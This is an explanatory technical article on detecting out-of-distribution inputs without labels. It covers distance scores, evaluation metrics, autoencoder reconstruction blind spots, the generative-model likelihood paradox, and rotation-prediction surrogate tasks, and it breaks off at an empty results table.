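# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs without labels: self-supervised and auxiliary training, and when the learned features fail to transfer

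## What it means to detect unfamiliar inputs without labels

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model is of a kind the model's training data did not contain. For example, classifiers of facial expressions usually learn seven basic expressions (surprise, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness, anger and neutral), but real faces show many more. Suppose the training photographs include no disgusted faces. The classifier outputs a probability for each expression in the training data, with no option for "something else", and the probabilities must add up to one. It therefore classifies a disgusted face as anger or fear, often with a probability close to one.

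Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Facial Expression Recognition*, trained classifiers with one expression missing at a time. Photographs of the missing expression ended up spread over all the known ones. (A classifier of everyday objects trained without cats, by contrast, labels nearly every cat a dog.)

A confident wrong answer is dangerous because it looks exactly like a confident right one, and whoever acts on it gets no warning. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%. Nor is a bigger training set a complete cure. A collection of disease images compiled today contains no future diseases, as Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) point out in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*

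### New classes and changed conditions

Inputs of the kinds in a model's training data are in-distribution (ID). Everything else is out-of-distribution (OOD). The trouble is with the word "kinds".

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes two ways data can differ from a training set. In a semantic shift, the classes change, as when a bicycle appears but the training data had only cars and pedestrians. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, for example because of a different drawing style or camera. Most researchers count only semantic shift as out-of-distribution.

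*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, formally defines a distribution as OOD if, for any δ < 1 and ε > 0, some region contains more than δ of its probability and less than ε of the ID distribution's. The region consists of input–label pairs, not inputs alone. A photograph of a car is therefore OOD for a collection of animal pictures, while a blurry photograph of a dog stays ID because "dog" is still the correct label. A detector without labels has only the input from each pair.

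The distinction between the two shifts also depends on the choice of classes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives the example of ImageNet-21K, a very large photo collection in which "beach" and "snow" are classes, though in most other collections they are backgrounds. The distinction depends on the application too. A scan from another hospital, made under another protocol, may show the same disease, which makes it ID by the usual rule. But Yang, Zhou and colleagues allow that a medical classifier may have to refuse any scan that departs from its training distribution.

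*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that existing methods for detecting new classes rely mostly on covariate shift, such as a change in image style. They therefore do well when the OOD images also look different, but tend to reject familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. This means a detector can score well on a benchmark by detecting a change of style instead of new classes.

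### Far, near and adjacent

How hard an OOD input is to detect depends largely on how similar it is to the ID data, so researchers group their tests by similarity. Far OOD inputs differ in both content and style. For example, the model trains on MNIST, small grey images of handwritten digits, and the OOD inputs come from CIFAR-10, colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, birds and trucks. Near OOD inputs come from a similar data set. A model trained on CIFAR-10 is tested on CIFAR-100, which has the same sort of photographs in a hundred other classes. Yang, Yu and Desell introduced the term adjacent OOD for held-out classes of the same data set. They remove a random quarter of the classes before training, so in a set of faces, the same person may appear smiling in the ID images and scowling in the OOD ones.

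Papers define near and far OOD differently. *MultiOOD* (2024) calls held-out classes of the same data set "near-OOD". *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) illustrates far OOD with a dog shown to a model trained on two breeds of cat, which many others would call near. For ImageNet, whose thousand classes are too varied to sort by meaning, *OpenOOD v1.5* groups the test sets by how badly detectors do on them, so near OOD is harder by definition.

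Distance between classes also differs from distance between domains. A domain is a broad kind of data, such as satellite images or colon pathology slides. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) describes domains as nested, the way cats are mammals and mammals are animals, so a domain's width depends on where one draws its boundary. This makes "near-domain" ambiguous. For a model trained on colon slides, it could mean a tissue type missing from the training set, on a slide from the same microscope, or it could mean a slide from a neighbouring organ. To detect the new tissue type, a model needs features that distinguish colon tissues from one another, whereas to detect the other organ it needs features that all colon slides share and other slides lack. A model can have either kind of feature without the other, so *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), a later paper from the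 same group, scores the two tasks separately.

### The parts of an unlabelled detector

Every detector that learns from unlabelled ID data has three parts. The first is a training objective, which gives the network a surrogate task in place of predicting classes. The second is the features, also called a representation, which are a vector z that the network computes for each input x. The third is an OOD score, a single number computed from z or from some output that depends on it. The score is higher for less familiar inputs, and the detector flags an input as OOD when its score exceeds a threshold. In *SSD*, by Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), for instance, the surrogate task is to match altered copies of the same photograph, and the score is a distance in feature space.

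If every training input carries the label "normal", a network can minimise its loss by giving every input the same answer, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They note that Deep SVDD, which pulls normal inputs towards a common centre, maps everything to a single point if training runs long enough. This is why networks are given a surrogate task that no constant answer can solve, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated.

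Dividing a detector into parts helps to explain why it fails. Changing the score is easy, but no score can recover a difference that the features do not capture, and the surrogate task largely determines what they capture. If hairline and skin tone are enough to match two copies of a face, the features may contain very little information about the mouth.

People accept this risk partly because labels cost money, especially fine-grained ones that need an expert. This was the main argument of Sehwag and colleagues. Unlabelled data is also far more plentiful, and sometimes there are no classes to label. A factory that inspects one product has thousands of pictures of good parts and no meaningful way to divide them up, and the inspector only wants to know whether the next part is normal. In Du and colleagues' definitions, a detector with labels must return either a class or "OOD", while one without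 labels only decides whether the input is OOD.

Some methods called "self-supervised" use information that an unlabelled detector should not have. Yang, Yu and Desell exclude a 2020 method by Mohseni and colleagues because it trains on OOD data, and a 2018 method by Vyas and colleagues because it uses ID labels. *SSD* has variants that use each kind of information. One takes one to five examples from each class of the OOD set it must detect, and another, SSD+, uses class labels to decide which images should have similar features.

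A common middle case is the auxiliary loss, which adds a surrogate task to an ordinary classifier's training:

$$L = L_{\text{sup}} + \alpha L_{\text{ssl}}$$

Here $L_{\text{sup}}$ is the classifier's loss on the labels, $L_{\text{ssl}}$ is the loss on the surrogate task, and α is the weight between them. The first term uses the labels directly. OOD data can also influence training through α, since researchers often pick the value that gives the best detection results. *OpenOOD v1.5* reserves separate validation sets for such choices because earlier work had tuned settings on the test data.

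### Two distance scores

Many detectors score an input by how far its features lie from those of the training data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first scale every feature vector to length one and then measure the distance to the k-th nearest training vector:

$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

With three training vectors, (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.8, 0.6), and k = 2, a test input's score is its second-smallest distance to them. An input at (0.96, −0.28) lies 0.28, 0.56 and 0.89 from the training vectors, so its score is 0.56. An input at (0, 1) lies 0.89, 1.20 and 1.41 from them, so its score is 1.20, which makes it the less familiar of the two. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first prevents a single odd training image from giving every input near it a low score.

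Mahalanobis distance compares an input with the shape of the whole cloud of training features. With mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread in each direction, the score is

$$s(z) = (z - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

The score here is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which ranks inputs in the same order as the distance itself. Suppose the training features are (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), and their variance is 8 along the horizontal axis and 0.5 along the vertical, so the score is z₁²/8 + z₂²/0.5. An input at (3, 0) scores about 1.1. An input at (0, 2) scores 8, although it is closer to the centre, because the training data varies much less in that direction.

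This rescaling can matter a great deal. Sehwag and colleagues tested how well each direction of the feature space separated CIFAR-10 (ID) from CIFAR-100 (OOD). The directions with the widest spread, which contribute most to ordinary distance, separated them worst.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features form a single, roughly bell-shaped cloud. If they form two clusters, the mean falls in the gap between them, and an input that lands there is scored as familiar. *SSD* can therefore split the features into clusters and use the smallest cluster score. Nearest-neighbour methods don't need the bell-shape assumption. A classifier's features failed the normality tests that Sun and colleagues ran on each class.

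### Measuring a detector

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose five ID inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five OOD inputs score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The OOD input scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 92%. With only five ID inputs, the detector has to accept all five to accept at least 95%, which puts the threshold at 7. It then also accepts the OOD inputs at 5 and 6, so FPR95 is 40%. If the ID input at 7 had scored 4.5 instead, the AUROC would be 100% and FPR95 would be 0%.

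Published FPR95 values may not be comparable, because *OpenOOD v1.5* reverses the measure. It sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and reports the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected. On the same ten scores, this gives 20% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same either way.

Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs raises 50 false alarms per thousand ID inputs. If one OOD input arrives for every thousand of them, at most one alarm in 51 is genuine.

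Sun and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance on the features of one classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Averaged over five OOD sets, the FPR95 was 29% for nearest-neighbour distance and 38% for Mahalanobis distance. But Mahalanobis distance did much better on photographs of house numbers (9% against 28%) and much worse on pictures of places (83.5% against 48%). A detector's result depends on the combination of features, score and OOD set, so it is risky to treat it as a measure of the surrogate task alone.

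The usual supervised baseline, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is maximum softmax probability. This method trains a classifier with labels and takes the largest of the class probabilities computed by its final step, the softmax function. A lower maximum indicates a less familiar input, so the OOD score is one minus the maximum.

The classifier's top probability detects OOD inputs better than its 91% confidence on pure noise would suggest, because most real digits get even higher probabilities. The AUROC in that test was 90%. It reached 95% with CIFAR-10 as ID and photographs of scenes as OOD. The method failed on facial expressions left out of training. Zhang, Yao and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 49.7% on one set of faces, about the same as random guessing, and 42.4% on another, where the classifier tended to give the missing expression a higher top probability than the expressions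 it had trained on.

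## Autoencoders and reconstruction error

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a short code. The encoder f turns an input x, such as the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit, into a much shorter vector z. The decoder g turns z back into an image x̂. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error between the two images:

$$e(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{x} = g(f(x))$$

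The task needs no labels, and after training the same error serves as the OOD score.

The code must be short because a code of 784 numbers could store every pixel, which would let the network copy any image. With 16 numbers, the network has to rely on regularities in its training images, such as that a digit consists of a few pale strokes on a black background. Detection assumes that unfamiliar inputs lack these regularities and are therefore reconstructed poorly. Training does not ensure this, because the loss measures error only on the training data.

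### Zero error far from the data

Suppose the normal points lie on the horizontal axis between −1 and 1, and the code is a single number. The best linear autoencoder encodes (x₁, x₂) as x₁ and decodes it as (x₁, 0), so it reconstructs every normal point perfectly. It reconstructs (0.5, 0.3) as (0.5, 0), with an error of 0.3² = 0.09, and (100, 0) as (100, 0), with an error of 0. The detector therefore scores (100, 0) as perfectly normal, even though it is far outside the training range, and rates the much closer point (0.5, 0.3) as more suspicious.

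Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, proved that this happens with any linear autoencoder. The best linear code of length d records an input's position along the d directions in which the training data varies most, known as its principal components. Put these directions in the columns of a matrix V, and centre the data on zero. The reconstruction of a row vector x is then xVVᵀ. Now take any point a = cVᵀ, where c is a vector of d numbers. Because the columns of V are perpendicular and have length one, VᵀV is the identity matrix, so

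$$aVV^{\top} = cV^{\top}VV^{\top} = cV^{\top} = a$$

The error is zero for any c, however long. A trained linear autoencoder may learn different encoder weights, but its decoder undoes the difference, so the result is the same.

Practical autoencoders are non-linear, and most use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Far enough outside the training data, moving further out no longer switches any unit on or off, so the network behaves linearly there and the same problem can return. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on two-dimensional data, such as 100 points from a bell-shaped cloud. They found a region well outside the cloud where the reconstruction error was almost zero, lower than in much of the area the cloud covered.

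Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large positive or negative inputs, did not have this problem on the same cloud. But when the training data formed two clusters, the sigmoid network also reconstructed points in a strip between them, where there was no data. Bouman and Heskes call this "interpolation" and use "out-of-bounds reconstruction" for low error beyond the edge of all the data.

They found both in images. They trained an autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of only two numbers so that they could map the entire code space. They decoded each point on a grid into an image, passed that image through the autoencoder and measured the error. One image, decoded from a point away from the codes of the training images, had an error of 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training image had an error of 8.47. The decoded image shared some strokes with the training digits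 but did not look like any of them. With a second autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, interpolation produced a blend of the two digits that had an error of 0.022, while the training images had errors of at least 1.61.

The decoder generated these images, so the experiment shows that blind spots exist but not how often a real OOD image would fall into one. The effect also depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and some blind spots disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. One out-of-bounds area contained slanted 1s, which a user would want the detector to accept. Someone who has only normal data cannot tell a good training run from a bad one. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching a trained network for images in its blind spots before relying on it.

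### How wide the code should be

Narrowing an autoencoder's code can stop it from reconstructing anomalies, but can also raise its error on normal inputs. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off geometrically. If normal data in three dimensions lies on the x-axis and the y-axis, a linear autoencoder that reproduces both lines must also reproduce every sum of their points, which together fill the xy-plane. It detects (0, 0, 1), which is above the plane, but it reconstructs (1, 1, 0) perfectly even though that point is on neither line. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness. If the code is too narrow to keep both lines, the network loses directions that only some of the normal data uses, and the error on normal inputs rises.

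Yamaç and colleagues illustrate this, again with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits. The autoencoder can't reproduce an 8 well, so the 8 gets a high error. But a 1 can lie close to what the three normal digits span together, so the autoencoder may reconstruct it well and fail to detect it as an anomaly.

Their remedy is to train on altered inputs as well. They add a disturbance to a normal image x to make x̃, and the network reconstructs x̃ as x̂. The additional loss is

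$$d(\hat{x}, x) + \max\bigl(0,\ \alpha\, d(\tilde{x}, x) - d(\hat{x}, \tilde{x})\bigr)$$

where d is a distance and α sets how far the output must stay from the disturbed input. The first term pulls the output towards the clean image. On its own it gives a denoising autoencoder, the idea on which diffusion models build. The second pushes the output away from the disturbed image, so the network cannot simply copy what it receives. Yamaç and colleagues report better detection on standard benchmarks, but their guarantee covers only the surroundings of the disturbances used in training. An unfamiliar class that differs from the normal ones in some other way may still get through.

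### Variational autoencoders and the likelihood paradox

Reconstruction error was only ever a stand-in for how probable an input is under the training distribution. A variational autoencoder (VAE) estimates that probability more directly. Its encoder outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve over codes, written q(z|x), and the network draws a code from it at random. Its decoder outputs a probability for every possible value of every pixel. The model also assumes that codes overall follow a standard bell curve p(z), so it can generate new images by drawing codes from p(z) and decoding them. Training maximises the right-hand side of

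$$\log p(x) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)$$

The first term measures reconstruction and is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the original pixels. The second penalizes codes that deviate from a standard normal distribution. A mean code of 100, like that of the distant point above, would add a penalty of about 5,000. Together the two terms give a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and a low likelihood should indicate an OOD input.

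Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that generative models often give out-of-distribution images a higher likelihood than images from the training distribution. They tested a VAE, PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and Glow, a flow. A flow is an invertible network that converts images into random noise and back, which allows it to compute the likelihood exactly. When trained on CIFAR-10, all three models gave photographs of house numbers (the SVHN data set) a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. They also gave MNIST digits a higher likelihood than Fashion-MNIST images when trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes.

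Researchers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.46 on CIFAR-10 test images and only 2.39 on house numbers, a large gap that amounts to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in each image. Glow models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to their own datasets, and the ImageNet model assigned slightly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference.

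These are far-OOD tests, which should be easy, but likelihood does badly on them. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) reports that the likelihood from a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 gave an AUROC of 19% for house numbers and 0.8% for MNIST, where the ranking was almost perfectly backwards. The VAE also reconstructed house numbers well, so reconstruction error would not have helped.

### Why simple images look likely

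Nalisnick and colleagues traced the paradox to low-level statistics. Take a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a second data set whose points all lie within 0.1 of zero. Those points get a higher density than most of the first data set, although as a group they look nothing like it. House numbers relate to CIFAR-10 in a similar way. Their average pixel values are about the same, but they vary less. If the two data sets have the same mean x₀ and covariances Σ_ood and Σ_id, the difference in their expected log-likelihoods is approximately

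$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl[\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\text{ood}} - \Sigma_{\text{id}})\bigr]$$

For a simplified version of Glow, the curvature term and the difference in variance are both negative, so their product is positive and house numbers come out as more likely, whatever weights the network has learned. The analysis also correctly predicts that fading an image towards grey raises its likelihood. However, the analysis is a rough approximation, and the result holds only for this simplified Glow.

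Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, proposed image complexity as the explanation. They took images of random noise, averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, and computed the likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood rose steadily as the images simplified to a single flat colour. They also losslessly compressed images from twelve data sets and compared the file sizes with the likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was below −0.9, so file size alone would have detected OOD images about as well as the generative model did.

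This suggested a correction. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension and the likelihood is in the same units, the score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

The compressor acts as a general-purpose model of images, and S is high when the compressor describes an image better than the trained model does. With this score, an image no longer looks in-distribution just because it is plain.

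Neither explanation accounts for why these models never generate house numbers despite assigning them high likelihood. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability. In a standard normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions, for instance, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 32 units away from it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore tested whether inputs had a typical likelihood instead of a high one. Their test needs a batch of inputs of the same kind, so it is of little use for judging a single image.

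*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to single images. It illustrates this with a three-dimensional model made of two Gaussians. The ID Gaussian holds nearly all the probability and is shaped like a disc, with spread σ in two directions and a tiny spread ε in the third. The OOD Gaussian holds a small share δ and is shaped like a needle, with spread σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The density at the centre of the needle is about δσ/ε times the density at the centre of the disc. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the needle is ten times as dense at its centre, but only one sample in a thousand comes from it.

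Kamkari and colleagues argue that simple images resemble the one-dimensional needle more than the two-dimensional disc, because they can vary in fewer ways. They estimate an image's local dimension from the trained model and accept the image as ID only if both its likelihood and its dimension are high. This also explains why the paradox occurs only with images simpler than the training data. If a model assigned high density to more complex images, they would also occupy a large volume, so the model would generate them.

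The cause is still disputed, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists typicality, estimation error and low-level features as competing explanations. Kamkari and colleagues have some evidence against estimation error, since a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST assigned lower likelihoods to its own generated images than to OOD images. Their account doesn't explain why the narrow region of high density should contain images of house numbers in particular, so they rely on earlier findings that flows mainly learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of image share. The explanations are therefore at least partly compatible.

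### Likelihood regret and other corrected scores

The complexity correction works well on Glow, but it can fail on a VAE. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for detecting random noise was about 3%. A VAE's likelihoods differ less between data sets than Glow's do, so the compressed size outweighs those differences.

Likelihood regret measures how much a VAE could improve its likelihood for a single input. The method computes the likelihood bound for the input, freezes the decoder, retrains the encoder on that input alone, and computes the bound again. The score is the difference between the two bounds. It is small for a familiar input, because the encoder has already found a nearly optimal code, and larger for an unfamiliar one. A simple image has a high likelihood both before and after retraining, so the subtraction largely removes the effect of its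 simplicity.

Freezing the decoder is important. When Xiao and colleagues retrained it along with the encoder, the network could fit any image and the AUROC for house numbers fell back to about 20%. The method is slower than the alternatives because it requires a small training run for every test image, though each run took less than 0.3 seconds on average.

The table gives the AUROC of three corrected scores for models trained on CIFAR-10, each compared with the plain likelihood of the same model.

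| Score | Model | House numbers | A set closer to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity correction (Serrà and colleagues) | Glow | 8% → 95% | CIFAR-100: 58% → 74% |
| Likelihood and dimension (Kamkari and colleagues) | Flow | 6% → 94% | Faces: 39% → 66% |
| Likelihood regret (Xiao and colleagues) | VAE | 19% → 88% | Scenes: 49% → 69% |

All three fix the failure on house numbers but leave the harder cases largely unsolved. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to texture, which is similar in faces, scenes and CIFAR-10's photographs. Two of the figures also overstate performance. Kamkari and colleagues calculated AUROC using the best possible pair of thresholds for each OOD set, which nobody would know in advance. Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with the model's training images. By that measure, CIFAR-10's own test images had an AUROC of 62%, so a good part of the 74% for CIFAR-100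 may only reflect that the model had not seen those particular images. With PixelCNN++ in place of Glow, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 54%, close to random guessing.

A better density model would not necessarily improve detection either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an experiment that fitted a set of Gaussians to the features of an ImageNet classifier, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the measured covariance step by step with the identity matrix. OOD detection steadily improved as the fit got worse.

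### Checking the code, or restricting it

Other repairs keep the plain autoencoder. An input like (100, 0) has no reconstruction error, but its code is far from the codes of the training data. To catch such inputs, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, added the code's Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction error, after dividing each by its standard deviation on held-out normal images.

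Each autoencoder was trained on a single MNIST digit, with the other nine digits as OOD. This tests detection of new classes within one domain, and the results varied a great deal from digit to digit. With 8 as the normal digit, reconstruction error alone had an FPR95 of 99.8%, meaning it accepted nearly all images of the other digits as normal. The combined score lowered FPR95 to 62.5% for 8, from 72% to 41% for 3, and from 51% to 26% for 9, but raised it from 27% to 66% for 5.

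The combined score also depended less on the width of the code. When the digit 2 was the normal class, widening the code from 4 numbers to 64 lowered the AUROC of reconstruction error from 90% to 70%, because a wider code lets the network copy more kinds of image. The combined score stayed at 92% or more.

Distance in the code space can help detect unfamiliar inputs only if the encoder gives them unusual codes. An encoder maps many different images to the same code, and Bouman and Heskes warn that an anomaly can share a code with normal data. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, Mahalanobis distance in a VAE's code space did fairly well with Fashion-MNIST as the in-distribution data, but with CIFAR-10 its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers was 28%.

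An ordinary autoencoder trained on 5s may also reproduce a 9, because it has learned to draw local strokes and the two digits share many of them. To prevent this, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, replace the input's code with a combination of learned codes typical of normal data. The network keeps these codes in a memory, 100 of them for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10. It compares the input's code with every code in the memory, sets small similarities to zero, and passes the decoder a weighted average of the few codes that remain. A network trained on 5s therefore turns a 9 into a 5 of a similar shape, and the reconstruction error is large.

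Gong and colleagues tested the memory with one class as normal and the other nine as OOD. It raised the average AUROC from 96.2% to 97.5% on MNIST and from 57.1% to 60.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, where the result was still not far above chance. Bouman and Heskes add that a memory makes the network harder to train and much worse at reconstruction.

A more fundamental fix is to make error depend on density, so that rare inputs must have a high error. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) states this aim and builds on the earlier normalized autoencoder, which treats low error as high probability. Because probabilities must add up to one, reducing the error on the training data must raise it elsewhere. In Kamkari and colleagues' comparison, a normalized autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 reached 92% for house numbers and 89% for faces, while their own method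 with a flow reached 66% for faces. The normalized autoencoder generates poorer images, but this hardly matters for a detector. Its results on house numbers and faces both involve a change of domain, so they don't show whether it would separate similar classes, such as cats and dogs.

### Similar classes

Reconstruction is poorly suited to separating similar classes because squared error counts every pixel equally. Most of a photograph's pixels belong to the background or to broad areas of colour, and few show the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. A network can get a low average error by reproducing edges and textures well, which are much the same in both animals. Digits are easier because their background is plain and their shape accounts for nearly all the error.

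In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a set of tests for agents that learn by trial and error, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) still say the main limitation of autoencoders is that they reconstruct some OOD inputs too well. The theory of Yamaç and colleagues also implies a conflict between a good error score and good features. An ideal autoencoder would turn every unfamiliar input into the nearest normal one, which would make the error large. But it would also move the codes of unfamiliar inputs towards those of normal ones, making the two harder to tell apart from the codes alone.

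## Rotation prediction as a surrogate task and as an auxiliary loss

In rotation prediction, a network receives an image turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and predicts which of the four angles was used. The task needs no human labels, because the angle applied to the image serves as the label. The network only has to work out which way up things are, so it doesn't have to reproduce the background as an autoencoder does.

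Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, introduced the task as a way to learn features for recognising objects. Let $R_r(x)$ be the image x turned by r degrees, and let $p(r \mid R_r(x))$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct angle. The loss is an average over the four copies:

$$L_{\text{rot}}(x) = -\tfrac{1}{4} \sum_{r} \log p(r \mid R_r(x))$$

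Rotation prediction works on photographs because people usually hold the camera level and most objects have a top and a bottom. To tell that a picture of a dog is upside down, the network has to find the dog and learn that its head is normally above its legs. Texture helps much less, since fur looks similar at any angle. Gidaris and colleagues found that their network responded most strongly to parts such as eyes, noses, tails and heads. They used multiples of 90 degrees because these rotations only require flipping and transposing the pixel grid. Rescaling an image leaves traces that the network could use to identify the transformation without recognizing the object.

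The resulting features worked well for recognising objects. Gidaris and colleagues trained the first two of a network's three blocks of layers on CIFAR-10 by rotation prediction alone, and the last block with class labels. The network reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 92.8% when all three blocks were trained with labels. However, the last layers of a rotation network seem to specialise in rotation. In a network with five blocks, a classifier reached 90% accuracy on features from the second block but only 50% on features from the fifth. A detector that measures distances between features may therefore depend heavily on which layer's features it uses.

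### The rotation loss as an OOD score

A network trained to predict the rotation of dog images should do worse on other objects, so its loss on a test image can serve as the OOD score. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 to the correct angles for the four rotated copies of a familiar image. The average loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.16. If the probabilities for an unfamiliar image are 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 1.11. Giving every angle a probability of 0.25 would produce a score of 1.39, and confident wrong predictions would produce an even higher one.

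Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) introduced this approach to anomaly detection in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*. They trained a network to distinguish 72 transformations, made by combining the four rotations with mirroring and nine shifts of position. Their simpler score averages the probabilities the network assigns to the correct transformations. Their main score also accounts for which wrong answers are typical of normal images, and does slightly better.

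They trained on one class at a time and treated the other classes of the same data set as OOD. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC averaged 86.0%, against 64.8% for the best competing method, and individual classes ranged from 72% for cats to 96% for cars. When they trained on only cats or only dogs and treated the other animal as OOD, the AUROC averaged 88.8%, while none of the competing methods, several of which used autoencoders, averaged above 53%. The method did worse on varied classes, with an AUROC of 58% when the normal class was "non-insect invertebrates", a broad group in CIFAR-100.

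In a small experiment, Golan and El-Yaniv also trained a network to tell a digit from its mirror image. When they trained it only on 8s, which look nearly the same in a mirror, the AUROC for detecting 3s was 64.6%. The AUROC rose to 95.7% when they trained on 3s and tested on 8s, because the network could learn the task on 3s and then failed at it on 8s. Training on 8s gave an AUROC of 91.9% when the task was instead to detect a shift of seven pixels. The transformation therefore has to be recognisable in the normal data and harder to recognise in other data.

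### A stronger unlabelled detector

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, tested rotation prediction both without class labels and as an auxiliary loss for a classifier. Their detector trained without labels has separate outputs for predicting rotation, vertical shift and horizontal shift. When trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, it averaged 90.1%, compared with 83.3% for rotation alone.

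They repeated the test with 30 classes from ImageNet. Rotation prediction alone reached 65.3%, and adding shift prediction raised this to 77.9%. The full detector, which also predicted whether an image had been resized and used self-attention to compare distant parts of an image, reached 85.7%. So much of the improvement came from the other tasks and the architecture.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that their detector beat a "fully supervised" baseline, which scored 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and 56.1% on ImageNet. The baseline learned to separate the one normal class from a large collection of other images. It had no labels for different normal classes, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of class labels.

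All these detectors had a single normal class, and the method is much weaker when the unlabelled training data contains several. Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, trained Golan and El-Yaniv's detector on nine CIFAR-10 classes together and tested it on the tenth, getting an average AUROC of 61.7%. They argue that a network trained on varied images learns to recognise transformations in general, even on unseen classes. Yang, Yu and Desell found that rotation features did no better on held-out facial expressions, cars and foods, with AUROCs of 46% to 51%.

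### Rotation beside a classifier

When class labels are available, rotation prediction can be the auxiliary loss in the weighted sum introduced earlier, here with λ as the weight:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

The classifier and the rotation predictor share every layer except the last, so both losses shape the same features.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained such a network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their OOD score combines the rotation loss with the classifier's confidence, which they measure by how far its class probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ are from a uniform distribution U:

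$$s(x) = L_{\text{rot}}(x) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(U\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

The paper prints a plus sign between the two terms, but confidence must lower the score if a higher score means a less familiar input. The table compares this detector with the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier.

| OOD set | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
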